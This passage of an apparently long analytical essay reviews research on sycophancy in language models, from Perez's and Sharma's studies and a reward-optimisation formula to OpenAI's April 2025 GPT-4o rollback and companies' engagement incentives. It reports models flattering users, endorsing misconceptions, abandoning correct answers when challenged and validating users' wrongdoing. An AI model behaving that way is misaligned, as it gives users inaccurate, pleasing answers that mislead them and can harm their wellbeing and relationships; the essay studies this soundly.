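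Perez and colleagues found that larger models matched the user's views far more often than smaller ones, but the amount of RLHF hardly mattered. Models with no RLHF scored about the same as the others, and by one reading of the graph, 1,000 steps of RLHF moved the score by less than five percentage points. They suggested that pretrained models learn this tendency from internet text, since people on discussion sites such as Reddit often talk to others who share their views. They added that RLHF doesn't train the tendency away and may reward models for keeping it.

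The blogger nostalgebraist found the result startling, because a short introduction gives a model little reason to be sure that the assistant in the dialogue shares the user's opinion. In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist tested OpenAI's models on the questions about language research. Two base models, davinci and davinci-002, sided with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, and larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. A commenter with access to the base version of GPT-4 found that it sided with the user 56.7% of the time.

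Two of OpenAI's later models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic. Text-davinci-001 was much less so than text-davinci-002, although OpenAI used the same method for both, training them to imitate answers that people had rated highly. Text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 may have learned from different ratings, in which case the choice of ratings mattered more than the method.

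Readers suggested technical reasons for the gap between the two companies' base models. One of the original researchers asked whether nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the flattering answer instead of counting how often it was more likely than the alternative. Switching to the second measure made little difference, as did restoring some words missing from the end of the prompt. Another reader suspected that Anthropic's model with zero steps of RLHF had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez and colleagues describe it as a pretrained model.

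The most likely remaining explanation is the pretraining text. A base model predicts how a document will continue, and people mostly agree with each other on some websites and mostly argue on others. Google's base models behaved like Anthropic's. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that versions of PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters sided with users, and did so more after training on instructions. That training used imitation and no reward, so the increase isn't evidence about the effect of training on approval.

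If slanted text usually continues with the same slant, a base model that repeats a user's views may be predicting the text well, without any tendency to please the user. But training on human approval can strengthen this agreement, whatever caused it.

Comparisons with newer base models have a further problem. Since about late 2023, pretraining text has included many conversations with ChatGPT. If RLHF made ChatGPT sycophantic, a new base model could learn from those conversations that chatbots flatter people, and do the same when a prompt casts it as one. Its developer's own RLHF might then add nothing, because the model already flattered people about as much as the reward favoured. A before-and-after test would seem to show that approval training doesn't cause flattery, even though an earlier model's approval training had caused it. Perez and colleagues' models are too old to have this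 problem.

### What raters choose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined the raters' choices directly. They first tested five assistants then in use: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. All five gave more positive feedback on a poem, argument or piece of mathematics if the user claimed to like it, and more negative feedback if the user claimed to dislike it. The assistants often abandoned a correct answer when the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

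Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer also reduced accuracy, by up to 27% for Llama 2. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet if asked.

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, but they had much else in common, so Sharma and colleagues turned to the ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had collected on helpfulness, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula to the raters' choices:

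chance that A beats B = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does, and each α is the weight raters seem to give that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors.

The effect was small, however. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. These data therefore show people leaning slightly towards agreement when other things are equal, not preferring flattery to truth.

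In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment, so agreeing with the user meant endorsing a false claim. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

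The 95% figure partly reflects a preference for explanations, because the bare corrections had none. The agreeing answers were also unusually good, since the researchers selected each one from 4,096 attempts by its score. The experiment therefore shows how often a capable model's best flattery might win, and ordinary flattery would probably win less often.

The human raters in this experiment couldn't look anything up, and they had no feelings of their own to protect because they were not the users who held the misconceptions. So when they chose a falsehood, they had probably failed to recognise it. This complicates Shapira and colleagues' "author-coupling conjecture" that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts. Independent raters should help when a mistake is peculiar to the user, but they will probably share a mistake that most people make.

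Sharma and colleagues also followed Claude 2 through its reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' misattributions more often. It was already sycophantic before this training began, so the researchers concluded that pretraining and imitation had probably contributed. They also pointed out that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it during training, but Claude 2's reward model did not remove it.

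### When optimisation increases agreement

If a model already flatters people sometimes and raters lean slightly towards flattery, how much difference will training make? Shapira and colleagues answer this with a short calculation. It starts from the usual RLHF objective, which maximises average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The policy that does this best gives each answer y the probability

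new probability of y = base probability of y × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β is the strength of the optimisation. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it, write w for the weight e^(βr), and let E[ ] mean the average over the base policy's answers. The old rate of agreement is E[A], the new one is E[Aw] / E[w], and the difference between them is

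change in agreement = (E[Aw] − E[A] × E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(A, w) / E[w]

Cov(A, w), the covariance of agreement and weight, is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than correcting ones. Because E[w] is always positive, optimisation increases agreement with a false belief exactly when agreement and the exponentiated reward are positively correlated under the base policy.

The result is easiest to see if all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another. The reward gap is then the difference between the two, and the formula becomes

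new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

When the gap and the strength are both 1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 2.72. For a model that agrees 20% of the time, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so it then agrees about 40% of the time. The table shows other cases.

| Agreement before training | Gap 1, strength 1 | Gap 1, strength 3 | Gap −1, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
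| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 40% | 83% | 8% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 27% |

The effect of the same reward depends heavily on how often a model already agrees with people. A model that agrees 1% of the time would agree half the time at a reward strength of about 4.6. A model that never agrees would stay honest at any strength, because training has no agreeing answers to make more common. For the same reason, a model that always agrees could not learn to correct people, however much the raters wanted it to.

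So in this theory, approval training amplifies or reduces sycophancy but never creates it. But a language model rarely gives any plausible answer zero probability, so strong enough pressure can make a very rare kind of flattery common, and users would reasonably say that the training had created it. The theory also treats every prompt separately, whereas in a real model, rewarding agreement on one subject can increase it on others.

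The difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting reliably predicts whether training will increase agreement only when optimisation is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every correction earns 1, while agreeing answers earn 0 nine times in ten and 5 the rest of the time. Agreement earns less on average, 0.5 against 1. At an optimisation strength of 0.2, a model that started at 20% agreement falls to 19.3%. At a strength of 1, it rises to 59%, because an agreeing answer that earns 5 has a weight of e⁵, about 148, while a correction has a weight of about 2.7. A developer who checked only the average would expect training to make the model more honest. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few high-scoring corrections reverse the direction as the strength grows.

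Agreeing answers can win most comparisons against correcting ones and still earn a lower average reward. Only these comparisons can create a gap in reward between the two kinds of answer, and the gap depends on the average log-odds of the agreeing answer winning. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so clumsy that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of correction. A survey that found most people choosing flattery most of the time would therefore not be enough to predict that training will increase flattery.

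### Testing the direction

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on Sharma and colleagues' questions, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges one the model has given. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The answers that endorsed the user's position scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar across three reward models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

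The reward favoured correction on most prompts, which counts against the view that raters simply want flattery. But on many questions, training would still push a model towards the user's mistake. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers produced the two sets of answers by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and these instructions may have changed its tone as well as its verdict. If reward models score an encouraging tone more highly, some of the measured gap is due to tone rather than agreement. The researchers did not control for length or warmth.

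They then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and tried best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. They had measured the gaps on answers from a different model, so the result didn't just restate the scores of the selected answers.

Best-of-N also depends on which answers the model generates, because the reward model can't select an agreeing answer if there are none. Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time, and its agreeing answers always score higher than its corrections. The best of four answers will then agree whenever at least one of the four does, which is 59% of the time. If corrections always score higher, the selected answer will agree only when all four do, which is 0.16% of the time.

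The exposure account predicts these results. They are weaker evidence against the corruption account than they seem, because best-of-N doesn't change the model's weights and so cannot corrupt the model. Testing whether training on approval does harm even when raters reward correction requires training a model. Shapira and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, and it agreed with users more often afterwards. But an overall increase doesn't show what happened on the prompts where the reward favoured correction.

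Sharma and colleagues found that using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of several answers made a model less likely to repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model made Claude 2 more likely to repeat the error. A supporter of the corruption account could argue that training did damage that selection did not.

The two procedures started from different models, though, since the researchers selected from answers by a version of Claude 1.3. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, the same reward can push two models in opposite directions, because the covariance depends on the answers each model gives. The reinforcement learning also used a different mix of prompts. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to apply selection and training to the same model on the same prompts.

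### Deferring and backing down

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting studies of base models. The researchers tested 13 versions of open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at different stages of training, including pretraining, imitation and preference optimisation (training on comparisons between answers). The models answered multiple-choice questions, so the researchers could read the exact probability of each option.

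They argue that counting how often a model changes its answer conflates the model's lead with the suggestion's push. The lead is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the option the user suggests. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The user's option can win only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a suggestion pushes it by 2, while a trained model has a lead of 5 and the same suggestion pushes it by 4. Only the base model changes its answer, although the suggestion moved the trained model twice as far.

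Training after pretraining made leads between two and twenty times larger, depending on the model and the questions. As a result, trained models often changed their answers less than base models did when a prompt included a wrong suggestion, even though they gave the suggestion no less weight. The larger leads also made them less likely to correct a wrong answer when the suggestion was right. A developer who reports fewer changed answers may therefore have made a model more stubborn without making it more honest.

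Base models already responded to claims in the prompt, and a professor's opinion shifted their answers more than that of a stranger who is almost always wrong. Across ten such comparisons, five model families and four question sets, the trained model matched its base model on the direction of the difference in 196 of 200 cases. But a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. Much of what looks like deference in a base model may therefore come from repeating an option's letter from the prompt.

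The results were different when the researchers challenged the model in conversation. After it had answered correctly, they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They sorted the questions into fifths by the size of the model's lead, from its loosest answers to its firmest. Base models mostly kept their answers and gave up almost none of their firmest. Released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. When the user named an alternative, several trained models gave in almost as often on their firmest answers as on their loosest. Qwen2.5 was an exception, whose released version resisted the user better than its base version on its firmest answers.

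This is the before-and-after difference that the plain corruption account needs, but it doesn't clearly show that approval is the cause. In the Tülu 3 family, the model backed down most after the imitation stage, and preference optimisation then made it back down less. In the OLMo 2 family, backing down increased at every stage. The comparisons used in preference optimisation also don't have to come from people.

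A supporter could reply that the examples in the imitation stage may include answers from existing chatbots, which had learned from their own raters to back down. This is possible, since OpenAI says its models learn partly from answers written by other models. But to show that approval caused the habit, researchers would then have to trace it through at least one earlier model, which Yao and colleagues did not attempt.

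Base models may also keep their answers for reasons other than honesty. If mentioning an option makes a model more likely to choose it, the model's own first answer should have the same effect, so a base model may be repeating itself. Other researchers have found base models less steady. In their literature review, Yao and colleagues report that Genadi and colleagues found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half of their answers when challenged, and that Blank and colleagues found that backing down grew mainly during preference training. Yao and colleagues' own test used single-letter answers and one challenge, and it didn't cover models that reason before they answer.

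Their distinction still explains a good deal. Perez and colleagues stated the user's opinion in the prompt and found that base models agreed with it, while many later researchers challenged a finished assistant and blamed its training. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) gives some further support for treating these as separate behaviours. It compared three proposed types of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the model's answers identified the type 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the three types perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. Similar answers can evidently come from different processes, so there may be no single explanation of where sycophancy comes from.

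The evidence favours the exposure account of why sycophancy rises or falls. Raters slightly prefer agreement, reward models learn this preference, and selection by those rewards increases agreement where the reward favours it and reduces it elsewhere. Changing the reward can also increase sycophancy suddenly, as in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But some of a model's flattery comes from pretraining text or the answers it learned to imitate, and reflects the people who wrote them rather than the raters. An exposure account limited to what trainers reward is therefore incomplete.

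The simple version of the corruption account is less well supported, because many models were never free of sycophancy. None of these studies tested whether training on approval prevents better dispositions from forming, so that version remains possible.

### Penalising agreement

If the direction of the reward determines whether agreement grows, a developer should be able to stop the growth by changing the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from every answer that agrees with a false belief:

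corrected reward = r − λA

They also work out the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its level in the base policy:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average weight e^(βr) of the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average weight of the correcting ones. If all answers of each kind earn the same reward, λ equals the reward gap. With the correction, a model that would have gone from 20% agreement to 40% stays at 20%. Of all the policies that meet this condition, the corrected one is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it should keep as much as possible of what the training was meant to achieve.

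The penalty does not reduce any sycophancy the model already had. To do that, a developer would have to penalise agreement more heavily. With a gap of 1 and a strength of 1, a penalty of 2 would lower the model's rate of sycophancy from 20% to 8%.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that prevents agreement from increasing on average. It would inevitably fit some questions badly. At a strength of 1, a penalty of 1 is larger than necessary for a question with no gap, but too small for a question with a gap of 2, where agreement would still rise from 20% to 40%.

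The more serious difficulty is detecting agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a model can endorse one by choosing its examples carefully. Any detector will make mistakes, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit them, for instance by flattering people in ways the detector misses. The developer also has to know that the user's belief is false. If she can establish that reliably, she could reward accuracy directly, but otherwise, as in most personal advice, she risks penalising the model for agreeing with people who are right.

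Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a network's internal signals, to detect signs of sycophancy inside a reward model. They then subtracted the probe's output from the reward, which made several open models less sycophantic.

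Sharma and colleagues got a comparable result without a probe. They added a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant acknowledged the request. They then scored the replies with Claude 2's reward model. Selecting answers by these scores produced less sycophancy than selecting by its usual scores. The reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers from flattering ones better than its usual scores reflected.

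Claude 2's reward model was still far from perfect at selecting truthful answers. Sharma and colleagues also asked a model for 4,096 sycophantic answers to each of their hardest misconceptions, then selected the answer that a reward model scored highest. With Claude 2's reward model, about 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic. With a hypothetical reward model that always preferred the truth, the figure was about 25%, because for some misconceptions none of the 4,096 answers was truthful.

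Both remedies support the exposure account's claim that changing the reward changes the behaviour. But Sharma and colleagues tested theirs by best-of-N selection, which chooses among a model's answers without retraining it, and Shapira and colleagues report that Papadatos and Freedman did the same. If a developer dropped the penalty, the same model would immediately return to the answers that the old reward preferred. These tests therefore can't show whether training on approval leaves a lasting habit.

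## Whose incentives a model learns: raters, users and companies

If a model flatters people because it was rewarded for doing so, it matters whose preferences shaped the reward. Paid raters follow a company's guidelines, while users have none and express their preferences by clicking thumbs-up and by deciding whether to come back. The company chooses how much each group's judgement counts, which figures to watch during testing and whether to release the resulting model. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 brought these interests into conflict, and the episode is unusually well documented.

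### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI first explained the episode on 29 April, saying it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a much more detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

OpenAI had begun releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April, and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

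The update combined several changes, partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added the reward signal from users' clicks, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user worsen the flattery in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The company often tests small training changes separately before combining them, and each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself.

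Shapira and colleagues' formula for how reward changes agreement shows that several harmless-looking changes can combine to increase agreement greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base policy agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, the optimisation strength is 3, and the main reward favours correction by 1. Training then reduces agreement to about 1%. Now suppose that three changes each move the reward towards agreement by 0.5. Any one alone would raise agreement to about 5%, which a tester could easily overlook. All three would raise it to 53%.

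The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

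Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the internal decisions behind the update in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times*. Engineers had built many candidate versions, and the one that won the A/B test was called HH internally. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and the rate at which people returned had by then become an important measure. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate people. Three employees said the team had set up a channel to discuss the problem.

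The interviews are consistent with the posts but add an important claim, that people's return rate favoured the version OpenAI later withdrew. OpenAI had listed "usage patterns" among the things it measures in A/B tests, but had not disclosed that result. If the employees are right, users influenced the outcome twice, first through clicks that shaped the model in training and then through return visits that helped it win the comparison.

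OpenAI made the mistake Kerr describes, rewarding approval while hoping for candour. It's less clear that its managers wanted flattery. They had no measure of it to weigh against the A/B results, and the specialists' complaint was vague. But they could have developed one, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had done so in 2022. The episode establishes at most that the company measured popularity carefully without measuring sycophancy, which is limited evidence of its motives.

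We learn even less from it about whether the reward had corrupted the model. OpenAI replaced the faulty version with an older one instead of retraining it, so nobody learned how easily better training would have repaired it. The change to the system prompt is a little more informative, because OpenAI said the change mitigated much of the harm. This suggests that the model could still be more candid when instructed to, but the company gave no figures.

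The older version, a late-March update known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. So even after the scandal, OpenAI accepted some of the flattery it disliked to keep those gains.

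OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to test some models on volunteers first. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but this will help only if people tire of flattery, and some may not. It did not promise in either post to stop training on users' clicks.

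The allegations in lawsuits over ChatGPT are not evidence about the reward signal that OpenAI added in April, though the suits may eventually make internal documents public. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Some of these crises lasted weeks or months, whereas HH was in use for only a few days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*, a later French report, counts at least 13 lawsuits and cautions that the reported links between GPT-4o and deaths don't establish cause.

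### Why users reward flattery

The A/B testers liked a model that the company's most vocal users soon complained about. A possible reason is that people don't recognise flattery when they receive it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, on how people respond to flattery. The researchers preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

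In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's replies supported the posters. Some participants read GPT-4o's reply, and others read a version the researchers rewrote to agree with the forum users. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

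The table shows how the average ratings of people who got the flattering version compared with those of people who got the critical one.

| Participants' rating | Imagined disputes | Own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
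| Trust in its integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People therefore rated the flattering chatbot as better and more trustworthy, although it left them less inclined to mend their relationships. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026), the version published in *Science*, added an experiment with 801 people. The researchers told some that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, though an AI had written every reply. People rated the supposedly human advice more highly, but flattery affected their judgement to a similar degree in both cases. In messages that participants wrote to the other party in the dispute, about 75% of those who received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattering ones.

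Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who used the critical one. Someone who clicks thumbs-up may therefore sincerely believe she got good advice but be badly placed to judge it. A model trained on her click would then reflect her mistake about the advice rather than a wish for comfort.

An important limitation of the experiments is that they compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Still, a preference for praise over condemnation doesn't show that people prefer praise to tactful honesty. In the live chats, the researchers also deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some of the people the critical chatbot condemned may have done nothing wrong. For them, a greater readiness to apologise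 wasn't necessarily an improvement. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because outsiders had already judged them, but participants had no relationship of their own at stake.

Even a modest preference for flattery could matter in training. The published margin of error for the live chats implies that, if we compared the ratings of one random person from each group, the flattering chatbot would come out ahead roughly 59% of the time, assuming equal groups and ratings that follow a bell curve. A reward model fitted to such comparisons would score flattery about 0.37 higher. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, a model that originally endorsed bad conduct 20% of the time would then do so 27% of the time at an optimisation strength of 1, and 61% at a strength of 5. So Sharma and colleagues' finding that paid raters lean slightly towards agreement is compatible with a model that flatters a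 great deal.

None of the experiments trained a model, and none checked whether participants came back. Cheng and colleagues think training on immediate satisfaction has "likely already shifted" models towards appeasement, but this is an inference. The GPT-4o episode supports it, because OpenAI trained on users' clicks and monitored whether people returned.

Return rates are also suspect because heavy use can accompany poor wellbeing. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may drive people to chatbots, so the chatbot need not have caused these outcomes. Either way, a company that counts daily use as success will count many of its unhappiest users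 as successes.

### How companies earn their money

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt and keep using a product. In *The Age of AI Flattery*, Rozado makes the same case by analogy with social media companies, which found they could hold people's attention by showing them what they already believed. He expects competition to make sycophancy worse.

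OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". But Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that flattered them, so OpenAI can't tell from the return rate alone whether users come back for usefulness or flattery.

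A company that sells subscriptions might answer that it has no reason to prolong conversations, unlike one that sells advertising. The difference is real but limited. The expected yearly profit from a subscriber is roughly

s × (F + (a − c) × m)

where s is the chance that she stays, F is her fee, a is advertising revenue per message, c is the cost of computing a reply, and m is the number of messages she sends. Without advertising, a is zero and every extra message costs the company money. Flattery can still pay by making her more likely to stay.

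Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the fee is $200, each reply costs the company 1 cent, and a subscriber has a 60% chance of staying and sends 5,000 messages if she does. Flattery raises that chance to 66% and the number of messages to 6,000, so expected profit rises from $90 to $92.40. If each message also brought in 2 cents of advertising, flattery would raise expected profit from $150 to $171.60. On these figures, advertising makes the gain from flattery nine times as large, but the company would still have a motive to flatter without it.

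Public leaderboards could push in the same direction. Some rank chatbots by asking visitors to choose between two answers, which gives developers who want a high rank a reason to produce whatever visitors choose. How much this favours flattery is uncertain, because flattery may be easier to notice next to a candid answer, and each of Cheng and colleagues' participants saw only one version.

Written policies don't settle whose incentives a model learns either. OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy when it released HH, but nobody had turned them into a test that could stop a release.

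Some commercial pressures work against flattery. Users ridiculed HH within hours, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Embarrassment gives a company a strong reason to remove flattery that users notice, but much less reason to remove flattery they mistake for good advice. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will solve the problem and suggest that regulators require companies to audit models for sycophancy before release.

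A company's response when candour proves unpopular is better evidence of its priorities than what it publishes. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as less validating and readier to challenge delusions, and outside specialists judged it safer, but some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to the company's internal messages. He wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Around the same time, OpenAI let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly".

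OpenAI evidently accepted some loss of popularity to make the model safer, then tried to win users back. Trying to win them back could be harmless, since a chatbot can be both friendly and honest, and in Cheng and colleagues' study tone made no clear difference to how flattery affected participants. But Ye and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic. A company aiming only for warmth could therefore bring back some of the flattery.

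### Whether newer models flatter less

If incentives explain sycophancy, it should change when companies change what they reward. Just after the rollback, experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix. Targeted measures might bring small improvements, but a full solution would require bigger changes in how companies develop and train models.

OpenAI says that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than a third as often as earlier versions, according to Tom's Hardware. Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5 remains substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a test of personal advice. Both can be true, because ELEPHANT covers behaviour that OpenAI's test may have left out, and a score can fall a lot and still be high. Comparing GPT-5 with its predecessors on ELEPHANT would show whether the improvement extended beyond OpenAI's own test.

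If such a comparison found no improvement in personal advice, a supporter of the corruption account could say that the fix had worked only in some areas, as she had predicted. Someone who favors the exposure account could reply that OpenAI had stopped rewarding false agreement but still rewarded comforting advice, because users like it. They could settle the disagreement only by examining what OpenAI rewarded.

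Independent tests of later models mostly concern users in distress. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 safer than GPT-4o, and that the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. OpenAI reports that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, its newer models followed its safety rules 99% of the time, up from 86%. By then it had withdrawn GPT-4o and worked with more than 80 licensed specialists on a new evaluation for such conversations. These gains are valuable, but a model that no longer confirms delusions may still flatter users in other ways, such as by praising a bad poem.

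The evidence on everyday flattery is less encouraging. Rozado simulated 2,400 conversations in which a user objects to a chatbot's first answer. The share of replies with hints of flattery ranged from about 10% for some models to more than 50% for others, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to flatter more than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the simulated users made wild claims, such as mind control by 5G, between 3% and 20% of replies offered some validation. Rozado calls the experiment informal. Another language model classified the replies, and it may have counted ordinary politeness as flattery, such as calling an objection insightful before rejecting it.

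A Stanford study supports the same conclusion. Губайловский's Russian report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more") describes how the researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three weaknesses, including sycophancy, grew worse.

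The contrast between flattery and invented references fits the exposure account well. Users are annoyed when they discover a fake reference, and developers can easily check whether a source exists, so both have an incentive to get the fault fixed. Flattery pleases users, and developers have no simple way to check for it. But the comparison can't separate the effect of pleasing users from the effect of being hard to measure, and a fault that is merely hard to measure might persist even if nobody liked it.

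Another recent test found less flattery overall. Researchers at the Technical University of Applied Sciences Würzburg-Schweinfurt in Germany wrote 192 questions in which someone describes manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it and asks whether it's all right. Chatbots challenged the behaviour about nine times in ten, according to the Bulgarian broadcaster БНТ Новини's article *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* ("When artificial intelligence agrees with us even when we are wrong"). They gave in more often on seemingly minor matters, such as white lies to a partner. The models were at least a year old, and each exchange was a single question and answer.

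Cheng and colleagues had found much more endorsement when they tested 11 models between March and August 2025. The models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 disputes in which the Reddit forum had found the poster at fault. On statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, their average endorsement rate was 47%, but that excludes replies that took no explicit position. Typically only 1,432 of about 6,500 replies remained, so the figure covers only the minority of cases in which a model gave a clear verdict. The researchers report the same pattern under other ways of counting. The difference from the Würzburg result may come largely from how each team worded its questions and scored evasive answers.

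The Bulgarian article reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all now test their models for sycophancy, and that the newest version of Google's Gemini misses the company's own target for a balanced model. OpenAI released HH in April 2025 without any such test. So far the clearest improvements are in conversations with people in crisis, where companies have also faced lawsuits and bad publicity. If everyday flattery has grown over the same period, companies may be concentrating on whatever others measure and penalise, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers do.

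### What outsiders cannot tell

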